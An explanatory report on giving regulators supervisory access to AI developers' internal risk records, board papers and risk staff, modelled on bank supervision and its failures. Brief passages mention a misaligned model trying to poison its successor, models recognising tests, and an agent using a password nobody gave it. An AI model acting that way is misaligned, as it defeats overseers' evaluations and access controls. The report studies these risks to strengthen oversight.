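# Regulators' access to AI developers' internal risk assessments, board papers and risk staff

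## What does it mean to supervise a company from the inside?

Supervision is continuing oversight of a company by public officials who can obtain information the company does not publish and have discretion over how to act on it. It developed in banking. The official title of the 1913 act that set up the US Federal Reserve includes the phrase "a more effective supervision of banking", as Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues note in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (2017). Bank supervisors today routinely read internal documents and interview staff. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now write internal documents about dangers that extend well beyond their customers and shareholders. Supervisory access would let AI regulators read those documents, question the people who wrote them and sit in on meetings about them, without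 needing to suspect a breach of the law first.

### Four ways to oversee a company

Public disclosure is the lightest form of oversight. A developer may publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them, and anyone can then hold the company to it. But the company writes the text and has reasons to leave things out. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives two such reasons. Some safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

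A confidential report to an authority avoids part of that difficulty. California and New York require large developers to send officials quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk (roughly, mass casualties or very large damage) from models in internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the two laws require summaries but not the underlying test data or raw incident logs, and contain no mechanism for verifying the summaries. An official can therefore learn from a summary that a company considers a risk low, but can't use it to check whether the company is right.

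*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an outside audit of an AI developer as rigorous third-party verification of its safety and security claims, combined with continuing evaluation against relevant standards and based on deep access to non-public information. When that definition appeared in January 2026, most third-party assessments still relied on public information and public products. In October, Anthropic began to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. That makes METR an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor working inside the company.

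Such evaluators work on agreed terms, which can limit what they publish. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that its findings rested on redacted material.

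Supervision is based on law. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills divides it into two elements. First, supervisors can gather information outside the normal process of investigation by reviewing internal documents, observing meetings, interviewing employees at all levels and asking for more data. Second, they have discretionary authority to act, from giving informal guidance to requiring changes, delaying product launches and taking formal enforcement action.

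Supervision also differs from regulation in the narrow sense of making rules. Eisenbach and colleagues make this distinction for the Federal Reserve, whose supervisors check whether banks comply with the rules but may also act against practices they judge "unsafe or unsound", even if no specific rule forbids them. This gives officials a lot of power, so Wills's full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, defends supervision only where no other approach can achieve the regulatory goal, the goal outweighs the risks of official discretion, and supervision could achieve it. On this test, the case for supervising AI developers depends heavily on how much disclosure, reporting and audit can achieve without it.

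### The three lines model

A supervisor inside a company needs to know which staff are supposed to know what. Companies usually divide these roles using the three lines model. *The Three Lines Model* (2020), published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, defines the first line as the people who provide the company's products and manage the risks that come with them. The second line is made up of specialists who add expertise and who monitor and challenge how those risks are managed. The third line is the internal auditors, who are independent of management and accountable to the board. The model has become standard in finance. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), international guidance for banks and their supervisors, describes the risk roles of business units, risk teams and internal audit in these terms.

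Suppose a bank's trading desk builds up a position larger than its limit. The traders and their manager should notice first because, as Arndorfer and Minto (2015) explain in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, first-line staff work with individual transactions every day and know where the controls are weak. The risk control department, in the second line, monitors the same limit separately and reports the breach even if the desk would rather explain it away. Internal audit later checks whether such breaches reliably reach the people who should know about them, and reports its findings to the board.

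*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how the same arrangement would work in an AI company. Suppose a laboratory wants to let a new model write and run code on its servers. The project's research lead would be responsible for the risk and would commission the tests. A risk team would challenge the results, perhaps by asking which kinds of misuse nobody had tried. Internal audit would check whether the safeguards work in practice, for instance by looking for ways a researcher could bypass the review required before such a model goes into use.

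Three offices connect this work to the board, whose members, as the IIA observes, often meet only a few times a year while holding other jobs:

- A board risk committee is a group of directors who oversee how much risk the company takes and how well management controls it.
- A chief risk officer (CRO) runs the second line. The Financial Stability Institute's *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023), a summary of the Basel principles, gives the CRO's department the job of identifying, assessing, monitoring, mitigating and reporting all material risks. The CRO needs direct access to the board, and the board or its risk committee should approve any dismissal.
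- An internal auditor makes no risk decisions and gives the board an independent opinion on those who do. The IIA asks that auditors have unfettered access to the people, resources and data their work requires.

A chief risk officer is part of management, even if they act independently. The Institute of Internal Auditors says that if a company has no internal audit and its managers commit fraud, the board must rely on those same managers to confirm what it is told.

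The model is popular, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own, including a survey of audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. That survey had 37 respondents and measured only perceptions. Schuett also reports common criticisms of the model, including that second-line staff are too close to the people making the money or lack the skill to challenge them, and that they may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. A regulator who reads the second line's reports faces that last problem too. Arndorfer and Minto proposed treating supervisors and external auditors as a fourth line that works closely with internal audit, but warned that poor information flows among the parties could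 cause new problems.

A more basic difficulty in applying this model to AI is that a right to read internal audit reports is worth little at a company with no internal auditors. Schuett wrote in 2022 that medium-sized laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind usually had neither an internal audit team nor a dedicated risk management team, and that the big technology companies that had both mostly used them for business risks such as litigation. Expectations have since changed. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commits signatories to assign clear responsibility for managing risk and to let staff challenge risk decisions internally.

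### The records at issue

Suppose a developer has just trained a model and wants its engineers to start using it. It would produce several documents that a regulator might want, starting with an incident log. Staff test the model and log what goes wrong, such as an agent using a password nobody had given it or a monitoring system failing over a weekend. Someone then uses the test results and incidents to write a risk report, arguing how large the risks from the company's models are. The company may keep a full version private and publish a redacted one. The catastrophic risk assessment is the company's written judgement of whether the model could contribute to mass casualties or very large damage, and it may be part of the risk report or a separate document.

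Next, a decision memo records who approved the model for internal use or for release, on what conditions, and over whose objections. Internal auditors, if the company has any, may report months later on whether the company kept to those conditions. Board papers are the agendas, reports, presentations and minutes of the board and its committees. They can show which of these matters reached the directors, and when.

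Records lose detail as they are passed up the company. A risk report might conclude that a danger is low even though two senior researchers dissented in the memo behind it, for reasons that appear in the incident log. The board's version might be a single slide. Someone who read only one of these documents would have trouble telling that the others contradicted it.

### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. A model may therefore have been in use for some time before its release gives outsiders a natural opportunity to examine it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and some never to be released. A system that can automate AI research gives its owner a lead over competitors, which the owner might lose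 by selling access to it. Kwon and Casper add that an internally deployed system is past development and performs real tasks. They cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code.

The AI models a company uses internally can differ a good deal from the ones its customers get. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request because they haven't been trained to refuse harmful ones. Internal systems may also have permission to read proprietary code, change experimental code, start training runs and use other AI systems, none of which a public chatbot can ordinarily do.

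Outside testers have mostly worked through external interfaces before release, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Such tests can miss problems in internal deployment, partly because they can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, that tries to poison its own successor during development. A clean test result on the finished product would not undo any damage already done. Apollo, which evaluates models for such behaviour, also lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, as a limit on what final tests can establish.

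Tests can also examine the wrong version of a system, since the public version may have safeguards that the internal one lacks. The internal version also keeps changing. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February, with further training, new tools and new tasks. Each change looks minor, yet by March the system may have quite different abilities. There may be no single day on which it passes from experiment to everyday use, so it may be unclear when a rule that requires a test "before deployment" applies. Users, journalists and independent researchers often notice problems in public products, but they never get to use the internal system.

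### Evidence about the model and evidence about the company

Even a perfect test of the internal model would not cover the procedures and controls around it. Apollo argues that many risks depend as much on these as on the model itself, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs and how staff respond when it behaves oddly. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also calls for assessing both the systems and companies' training, deployment, oversight and safeguard practices.

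Evidence about the model includes capability tests, logs of its behaviour and experiments on its internal workings. Evidence about the company includes decision memos, audit findings and minutes, which show what people knew, what they decided and whether they kept to it. One kind can be reassuring while the other is alarming. A careful committee can approve a dangerous model because the tests were bad, and a company that ignores its own procedures can happen to build a harmless one. Incident logs can provide both kinds of evidence, since an entry may record what the model did and how long people took to react.

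Eisenbach and colleagues describe a strategy for supervising banks in which the bank remains responsible for identifying and managing risk. Supervisors examine whether its processes for doing so are strong, but they also assess its financial strength for themselves, especially its capital and liquidity. They can then compare those figures with the bank's own account. AI has no agreed measure of a model's safety that could be used in the same way, so minutes and memos would be harder to check at a frontier developer than at a bank.

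### A ladder of access

Access to all this material comes in degrees. The following ladder runs from the least intrusive arrangement to the most.

| Rung | What officials can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public document | What the company publishes for everyone | A safety framework or redacted risk report |
| 2. Summary sent to an authority | The company's own condensed account, in confidence | Quarterly summaries under California and New York law |
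| 3. Documents on request | Particular records that officials ask for | Powers to request further documentation under EU rules |
| 4. Standing access to documents and staff | Internal records and employees, as a routine and without suspicion of a breach | Bank supervision |
| 5. Officials in the building or at meetings | Work and discussion as they happen | US nuclear inspectors stationed at power plants |

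Moving from the third rung, a power to request documents, to the fourth, standing access, makes more difference than it may seem. As Kwon and Casper stress, a power to request documents helps only officials who know what to ask for and whom to ask, and internal deployment has few outward signs that would prompt a question. New York's law requires large developers to register, so officials can identify the companies, but not the systems they run internally. With standing access, officials can find a memo they didn't know existed. On the fifth rung, they can also learn what people said before the minutes were written.

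The ladder ranks what someone may see, not their power to act on it. METR has employee-like access at Anthropic, which puts it near the fourth rung, but it has no public authority to order a change. A regulator that can impose heavy fines may have only second-rung access.

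## How do bank supervisors use board minutes, risk officers and audit reports?

Congress gives US bank examiners access to banks' internal papers. Section 481 of Title 12 of the US Code lets examiners of national banks look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Three federal agencies share the work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises most other state-chartered banks. In a rule published in the Federal Register (2026), the OCC and FDIC explain that their examination powers help them raise concerns before a problem amounts to a violation of law.

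Other countries give their supervisors similar powers. The Basel Committee's Core Principles, which it last revised in 2024, are the minimum standards for bank supervision worldwide. They call for supervisors to have full access to a bank's board, management, staff and records.

### The examination cycle

Section 1820(d) of the same title requires a full on-site examination of each insured bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), by former Federal Reserve governor Tarullo, describes dedicated teams that each monitor one of the largest banks continuously and often talk to its officials.

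The OCC's *Corporate and Risk Governance* (2019), a booklet in its handbook for examiners, explains how to examine a bank's board and risk management when a basic review is not enough. Examiners start with what the agency already has, including earlier examination reports, internal and external audit reports, the auditors' working papers and management's replies to past criticism. They then obtain the bank's own papers, including the packages that directors receive before meetings, board and committee minutes, key risk reports, internal risk assessments, the board's assessments of itself, and records of how the bank approved new products.

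Next, examiners ask managers what has changed since the last visit, such as new executives or a new strategy. They choose which procedures to follow only after that, and the OCC notes that they will seldom need all of them. At the end they must reach a conclusion, and the booklet provides a template sentence for rating the board and management each as "effective" or "ineffective". The bank's directors receive a report of the examination, and examiners begin the next cycle by checking what the directors did about it.

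### Reading the minutes

The OCC expects minutes to record what the board discussed, decided and postponed, who attended, and how each director voted. The bank should also keep everything it sent to directors for the meeting. An examiner can then compare the information directors received with what they did.

Examiners read and summarise the minutes of every board meeting since the last examination, and those of the committees in their assigned areas. They look for directors who are often absent and for individuals who dominate the discussion. They note new lines of business and ask how these fit the bank's strategy. They also check whether the board reviewed audit and examination reports, and what it did to correct the problems those reports described.

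The OCC also has examiners follow up when the minutes omit a transaction between the bank and one of its directors. Examiners are to find out why the board did not discuss it, how it was approved and whether the director abstained from the vote.

Above all, examiners look for evidence of what the OCC calls "credible challenge", meaning that directors questioned management's proposals. A line in the minutes such as "the committee noted the report" doesn't show that anyone read it. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness* (2021), which applies to US banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets, similarly says that directors should challenge management when they see weaknesses or when the information is incomplete. Directors may work from summaries, but the Federal Reserve expects those summaries to have enough detail for an informed decision.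 It also expects directors to judge the quality of the information they receive and to ask for more when they need it.

Minutes are an imperfect record of all this. Directors can correct them before the board ratifies them, and the OCC warns that shareholders who sue may be able to obtain them. A bank's lawyers therefore have a reason to keep minutes short, though examiners want them to be full. If the minutes show no challenge from directors, an examiner can't tell from them alone whether the directors raised none or the secretary left it out.

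At a stockholder-owned federal savings association, however, a director who disagrees with a decision has a strong reason to put that on record. The law presumes that a director who attends a meeting agreed to its decisions unless the minutes record a dissent or abstention, or the director promptly files a written dissent.

### Questioning the chief risk officer

The OCC lists what examiners need to establish about a bank's risk management, though it doesn't give them a script for interviewing the chief risk officer. They need to find out whether the officer has enough stature in the bank, whether the risk team takes part in management's key decisions, and whether it tells the board when the bank strays from its risk appetite (the amount and types of risk that the board has agreed to take). They also need to judge whether the bank's risk assessments are "candid and self-critical".

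In conversation, an examiner could ask more pointed questions, such as which proposals the risk officer opposed last year and what happened to them, when the bank last broke one of its own limits and how long the board took to hear of it, or whether anyone edits the officer's reports before directors see them.

Risk officers' answers are useful partly because examiners can check them. An officer who claims to have warned the board about a fast-growing loan portfolio should be able to point to the warning in the risk committee's papers. If it isn't there, the officer may be misremembering, may have given the warning only in private, or may have put it in writing and seen it removed. The examiner would draw a different conclusion about the bank in each case.

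Supervisors also consider the risk officer's position. The Federal Reserve expects a bank's risk committee to oversee the risk team's budget and staffing and to give the team direct access to the committee. It expects the board to act if business lines unduly influence the risk team or if decision-makers ignore the team's views.

The OCC also has examiners find out from managers and employees whether they know the limits they work within and what to do after a breach. A risk officer may describe a good procedure for reporting breaches that the traders don't know about. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), which restates its 2015 principles, also lists interviews with directors and staff as a way to evaluate a bank. For banks whose failure could damage the wider financial system, it recommends more frequent contact, particularly with directors, senior managers and the heads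 of risk, compliance and internal audit.

### When supervisors rely on internal audit

No supervisor can check every control in a large bank, so internal auditors do much of the checking. The Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026), which restates a paper from 2012, includes the minutes of all the bank's decision-making bodies among the records auditors should be able to see. Supervisors should meet the auditors periodically to discuss their findings and plans, and may ask for their reports. Supervisors decide case by case whether senior managers should attend, and an auditor may well speak more freely about a manager who is absent.

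Supervisors rely more on internal auditors' work when it is better, as the Federal Reserve's *Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing* states explicitly. Under the Basel Committee's approach, supervisors assess the auditors' competence, their standing in the bank, how the bank pays them and whom they report to. Supervisors should also be able to challenge the auditors' work, even if they think well of it. If they find the audit team inadequate, they should require the board to write a plan to fix it, and should reconsider how risky the bank is and how much work to do themselves.

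When a bank's head of internal audit leaves, the bank should promptly tell its supervisor and explain the circumstances, and the supervisor should consider meeting the person who left. The meeting would give someone who lost the job for pressing an unwelcome finding a chance to say so. The head of internal audit should tell the board if senior managers and the risk team disagree significantly about how much risk the bank faces and the risk team hasn't reported the disagreement.

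The Federal Reserve has recently begun to rely more on banks' internal auditors to confirm that problems have been fixed. Under its *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), examiners should not repeat a bank's own check of a fix, with exceptions such as when supervisors have judged the bank's internal audit ineffective or unsatisfactory. This avoids duplicate work, but if supervisors rate the auditors too generously, many unfixed problems could get through. The Basel Committee also warns boards against assuming that their auditors are doing well merely because the supervisor has found no fault with them. If supervisors and boards each rely on the other's judgment, it's possible that neither has assessed the auditors.

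### From a finding to a formal demand and a rating

Most of what supervisors tell banks is not legally binding, as Tarullo notes, though banks usually act on it. The mildest form is a supervisory observation, a suggestion the bank is free to reject. According to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a bulletin on the new rule, management does not have to present an observation to the board.

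A Matter Requiring Attention is a more serious concern, one that the OCC and FDIC say must go to the board of directors and that the bank must correct. Since 2 November 2026, their examiners have had to apply a narrower test before issuing one, and either of two grounds satisfies it. The first is conduct contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. That conduct must also have caused material financial harm or, if it continued, could reasonably be expected to cause such harm or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The second is a violation of banking law, though the agencies intend to use this ground only for substantive violations. Examiners must give the bank the basis for their decision.

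The Federal Reserve did not join this rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The Fed also has a more urgent grade of finding, the Matter Requiring Immediate Attention.

Supervisors can go beyond these findings and take enforcement actions, including orders to stop a practice, fines and the removal of bank officials. The OCC and FDIC now base such actions on an "unsafe or unsound practice" that has not yet done material harm only if it is likely to cause such harm or a material risk to the insurance fund. This standard is higher than the one for a Matter Requiring Attention, and failure to fix a Matter Requiring Attention does not automatically meet it.

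Early supervisors had fewer options. Tarullo recounts that the OCC's first examiners could demand that a bank change an imprudent practice, but the OCC could enforce the demand only by closing the bank, and only if the bank had also broken a statutory requirement. Closing a bank could deprive a growing economy of credit, so the OCC often held back. In 1966 Congress gave supervisors the power to order banks to stop unsafe practices, and in 1978 it let them impose fines.

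Examiners also use what they learn to rate banks. The rating system for individual banks, known as CAMELS, covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, each on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. Minutes, interviews and audit reports count most toward the management rating, because it reflects how well the board and managers identify, measure, monitor and control risk. For large banking groups, the Federal Reserve uses a different system with three ratings, and the rating for governance and controls takes account of the board's effectiveness. A poor rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premiums and hinder a merger.

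### Following one weakness to the board

Suppose a bank's internal auditors find that 40 of the servers handling its payments run an operating system that no longer receives security updates. They rate the problem as serious, and the head of technology promises to replace the servers by June. In their Federal Register notice, the OCC and FDIC give this kind of weakness as an example of one that could justify a formal finding, because attackers commonly exploit it and controls elsewhere may not make up for it.

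The examiner begins with the audit report and the working papers behind it. The working papers list all 40 servers, while the report mentions "some older equipment". There may be an innocent reason, such as most of the servers turning out to be switched off. But the technology department may also have talked the auditors into softer wording, so the examiner asks the head of internal audit who changed it and why. If the technology department was behind the change, the examiner has to trust the bank's other audit reports less.

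The examiner next checks the risk committee's papers for March. If they don't mention the servers, the finding may have gone to the audit committee instead, which would be normal. If neither committee received it, the examiner asks the chief risk officer. The officer may never have heard of the problem, which means the bank's auditors and risk staff don't share information. It is more serious if the officer included the problem in a draft and the chief executive's office removed it, because that means the officer lacks independence.

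The papers might also mention the finding in a form that nobody would recognise, such as the single line "technology renewal on track" when the deadline has already moved from June to December. Directors who read that line would have no reason to ask a question. The examiner would first criticise the managers who wrote it, then ask why the committee accepted so little detail.

If the papers describe the problem properly but the minutes record only that the committee received them, the examiner needs to talk to the directors. If the committee's chair can explain the danger and remembers insisting on a deadline, the bank needs better minutes, but if the chair can't recall the subject, it needs better oversight.

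The full board's minutes for March may not mention the servers, but this would be little cause for concern, because boards delegate such matters to committees and receive reports or minutes from them. By December, however, the deadline has passed twice, and the head of internal audit should have told the board or its audit committee that management has not fixed the problem. If neither the board's minutes nor the committee's mention it, that would suggest that reporting from the auditors to the directors isn't working.

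Finally, the item may drop off the list of open findings. That is good news if auditors tested the replacement servers and closed the finding. If management accepted the risk instead, the examiner asks who had the authority to accept it and whether the decision fits the board's stated risk appetite. If there is no record of anyone closing the finding, the examiner has reason to wonder whether others were dropped the same way.

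How the examiner then classifies the problem depends partly on the agency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve now presumes that a weakness the bank found itself deserves only an observation, even if it would otherwise justify a formal finding. This gives banks a reason to look for weaknesses, though this bank lost track of what it had found. An OCC examiner could issue a Matter Requiring Attention about the servers if a failure could reasonably be expected to do the bank material financial harm. The thin minutes alone would probably not justify one, but they could still count against the bank's management rating.

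### Do supervisors attend board meetings?

American examiners mostly read about board meetings afterwards and meet directors separately, for instance to present examination results. The Basel Committee suggests that supervisors might meet a full board once a year and its chair or committee chairs more often. It does not ask them to sit in on ordinary board meetings.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, puts more weight on individuals. A bank's chief risk officer and head of internal audit need the PRA's approval before taking up their posts, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. The PRA can require documents, and it can have an outside expert review part of a bank at the bank's expense. Its rules also require banks to volunteer anything the PRA would reasonably expect to know. PRA supervisors regularly meet executives and outside directors,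 and sometimes observe a board meeting.

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area through teams that combine its own staff with national officials. The 2013 EU regulation that set up this system lets them demand records, interview people and inspect premises. ECB supervisors also attended board meetings as observers during a 2015 review of bank governance.

A supervisor who sits in on a board meeting can see things that the minutes leave out, such as a director who asks a good question and gives up after a vague answer. But directors who know that a supervisor is listening may prepare more carefully than usual or settle awkward matters beforehand. With minutes, an examiner can review a whole year of meetings, including ones that nobody expected to be important.

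### Privilege and confidentiality

Two legal protections make this access easier for banks to accept. The first protects legal privilege, which lets a company withhold its lawyers' advice from opponents in lawsuits. A company usually loses the privilege if it shows that advice to an outsider. Board papers contain a lot of legal advice, so without some protection, a bank that showed them to an examiner might have to disclose them to anyone who later sued it.

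Under Section 1828(x) of Title 12, which Congress passed in 2006, a bank that gives privileged information to a federal banking agency, a state bank supervisor or a foreign banking authority in the course of supervision keeps its privilege against everyone else. If an examiner reads a lawyer's memo about the bank's chances in a lawsuit, the other side can't argue that the bank has given up its right to withhold the memo. The provision doesn't make ordinary papers privileged. Banks and agencies have also long disputed whether examiners can insist on seeing privileged papers, and the provision doesn't resolve that question.

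The other protection is the confidentiality of supervisory information, which includes examination reports, ratings and Matters Requiring Attention. The agencies treat this material as their property, even when the bank holds a copy, and a bank generally needs permission to disclose it beyond its own people and certain advisers. The Freedom of Information Act exempts examination reports from public requests. Courts also recognise a privilege for examiners' opinions, although a judge can override it for good cause. A litigant can still seek a bank's own minutes from the bank, even if an examiner has read them.

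Confidentiality lets managers admit to a weakness without alarming depositors, who might rush to withdraw their money if they learned of a bad rating. It also means that outsiders ordinarily can't see which warnings a bank received, whether it ignored them, or whether its examiners missed the problem. Tarullo argues that even agency heads have difficulty monitoring the supervisors who work for them, and that this difficulty makes the agencies less accountable to Congress and the public.

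## Has this access prevented bank failures?

Bank supervision has probably prevented some failures, but nobody knows how many. When a bank drops a dangerous practice because an examiner found it in the minutes, confidentiality rules keep the episode private. Failures leave more evidence, partly because US law has since 1991 required an inspector general to investigate every bank failure that causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, as Tarullo explains. Most of these reports cover small banks, because governments have usually rescued large ones. In spring 2023, however, three large American banks failed within two months, and the Federal Reserve published many of its confidential documents about the first of them.

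### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, mostly by taking deposits above the deposit insurance limit, and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw their deposits. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and was trying to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that day.

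Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors already knew a lot about its weaknesses. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review reports that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Twelve were Matters Requiring Immediate Attention, the more urgent grade. Three of these date from May 2022, when the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2022) and California's banking regulator wrote to the directors about the board's effectiveness and the bank's risk management.

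The review makes it possible to compare what supervisors learned with what they did about it:

| Date | What supervisors learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | The bank had basic weaknesses in managing liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals | Issued six findings but kept the liquidity rating satisfactory |
| May 2022 | The board, risk management and internal audit all fell short | Issued three urgent findings |
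| July 2022 | The bank failed its own liquidity stress test | Treated the shortfall as "operational" and issued no finding |
| August 2022 | Earlier examinations, taken together, showed deficient governance | Downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 and planned an informal enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | The bank's simulations of interest rate risk were unreliable | Issued one finding and planned another downgrade |
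| December 2022 | Clients had moved out a net $49 billion during the year | Sent a memo to senior officials |

Supervisors also misjudged one of the risks that mattered most. The bank had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 its managers dealt with a breach by changing the model's assumptions about deposits, without reducing the actual risk. Examiners noticed weaknesses in this area in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but until November 2022 they only gave the bank advice about them. According to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), supervisors seem to have been reassured because the bank was buying government-backed bonds, which are safe from default but still lose value when interest rates rise.

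Board papers alone would not have corrected this mistake, because managers' updates to the directors did not properly highlight the bank's liquidity problems until November 2022. The failed stress tests and broken limits were in other internal records. An examiner who compared those records with the board papers could have discovered both the liquidity problems and that the directors weren't being properly told about them.

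Supervisors acted late partly because they were reluctant to contradict a recent rating. In autumn 2021 a new, larger team considered rating the bank's governance as deficient. According to the Federal Reserve, the team and its colleagues decided they lacked enough support for a downgrade, because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before. They postponed the ratings, and the downgrade came in August 2022.

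Staff also told the reviewers that they had felt pressure since about 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, though no written policy required this. In 2021 supervisors told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement about its information technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Scheduled supervision hours at the bank also fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank was growing fast.

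No one higher up caught the problem either. The San Francisco supervisors usually sought agreement from staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington before changing a bank's rating. The same staff also evaluated San Francisco's work and rated its supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022.

The Federal Reserve was reviewing itself, and it acknowledges that it can't tell how much the change in policy mattered. Tarullo adds that such reviews benefit from hindsight and contain little about what supervisors said to each other, so it is often unclear whether someone raised the right concern and lost the argument. Weak rules also contributed. The Federal Reserve estimates that under the pre-2019 requirements, the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and would have had to respond whatever its examiners thought.

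### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, made the trades. Other traders nicknamed the man behind the positions the "London Whale" because they were so large. JPMorgan easily survived the loss, but the case is still a useful test of access because OCC examiners were working inside the bank at the time.

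The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) found fault with both the bank and the OCC. JPMorgan's routine reports to the OCC did not give separate figures for the portfolio, which hid its losses in larger totals. The OCC did not notice when some of the investment office's monthly reports stopped arriving. Meanwhile, the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012, measured by the face value of its contracts.

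Other warnings did reach the OCC. The investment office repeatedly broke its risk limits, but examiners did not investigate. In January the bank adopted a new model that cut the portfolio's estimated risk by about half, and examiners did not question that either. When press reports about the trades appeared in April, the OCC at first accepted the bank's assurances that there was little to worry about. The subcommittee concluded that the bank had tried to hide the losses from regulators, and it also criticized the OCC for failing to discover the trades and investigate them properly (Los Angeles Times, 2013).

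The missing reports show that a right to see every document doesn't help much if nobody keeps a list of the documents that should arrive. The unread warnings are harder to excuse, because when a bank breaks its own limits and then adopts a model that shows less risk, its supervisor should obviously ask why. Silicon Valley Bank's managers did something similar ten years later.

### Measuring the effect of supervision

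Cases like these can't show whether supervision works on average, because investigators choose cases where something went wrong. A simple comparison of heavily and lightly supervised banks would also mislead. Supervisors spend more time on banks already in trouble, so supervision would appear to make banks worse.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, got around this difficulty by using the fact that similar banks can get very different amounts of supervisory attention depending on where their headquarters are. Each of the 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks supervises the banking groups in its own district, and the district boundaries reflect where banks were in 1913. A group with $20 billion in assets would be one of the largest in the St Louis district, where the biggest had $26 billion in 2014. It would get much less attention in the New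 York district, where the biggest had $2.6 trillion.

The researchers first confirmed this with supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014. The top banks in each district (roughly the five largest) received more than twice the hours that their size, complexity, performance and ratings would predict. The researchers then matched each top bank with two similar banks that were not at the top of their own districts, and compared their results from 1991 to 2014.

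The share of troubled loans was about 25% lower at the top banks than at their matches, although this difference was only weakly significant. Their earnings were also about 40% less volatile. The researchers estimate that a 20% increase in supervisory hours is associated with a 9% to 10% drop in earnings volatility, which protects a bank from default about as well as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. The benefit was largest in downturns. The researchers found no sign that the top banks had lower profits or slower growth as a result.

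This is good evidence that more supervision makes banks safer, but the study shows only lower risk, because failures were too rare in the sample to measure. It compares banks that received more supervision with banks that received less, and has no unsupervised group. It left out the very largest banks because they had no suitable matches, and the largest that remained had just under $100 billion in assets, so the results may not apply to a bank like JPMorgan. The study also counts supervisors' hours without recording how they spent them, so it can't separate the value of reading a bank's minutes from that of checking its loans. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervision may work partly by giving a bank's risk managers more influence over its decisions, but they did not test this.

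Other research mostly agrees. Hirtle and colleagues cite two 2017 studies in which banks took more risk and earned less after a nearby supervisory office closed. They also cite work by Rezende and Wu, who compared banks on either side of a legal threshold and found that those examined more often had higher profits and lower loan losses. However, several studies have found that tougher supervisory standards slow lending growth. Tarullo concludes that the research as a whole shows that supervision contributes to bank safety.

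### Two reviews built on board papers

Two Australian reviews come closer to testing the value of board papers. In 2017 Australia's financial intelligence agency sued Commonwealth Bank, one of the country's largest banks, over breaches of money-laundering law, including thousands of late reports of large cash deposits. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, appointed a panel of three to find out how the bank's governance had allowed this. The panel's 2018 report, *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia*, drew on interviews and internal documents, including board and committee papers.

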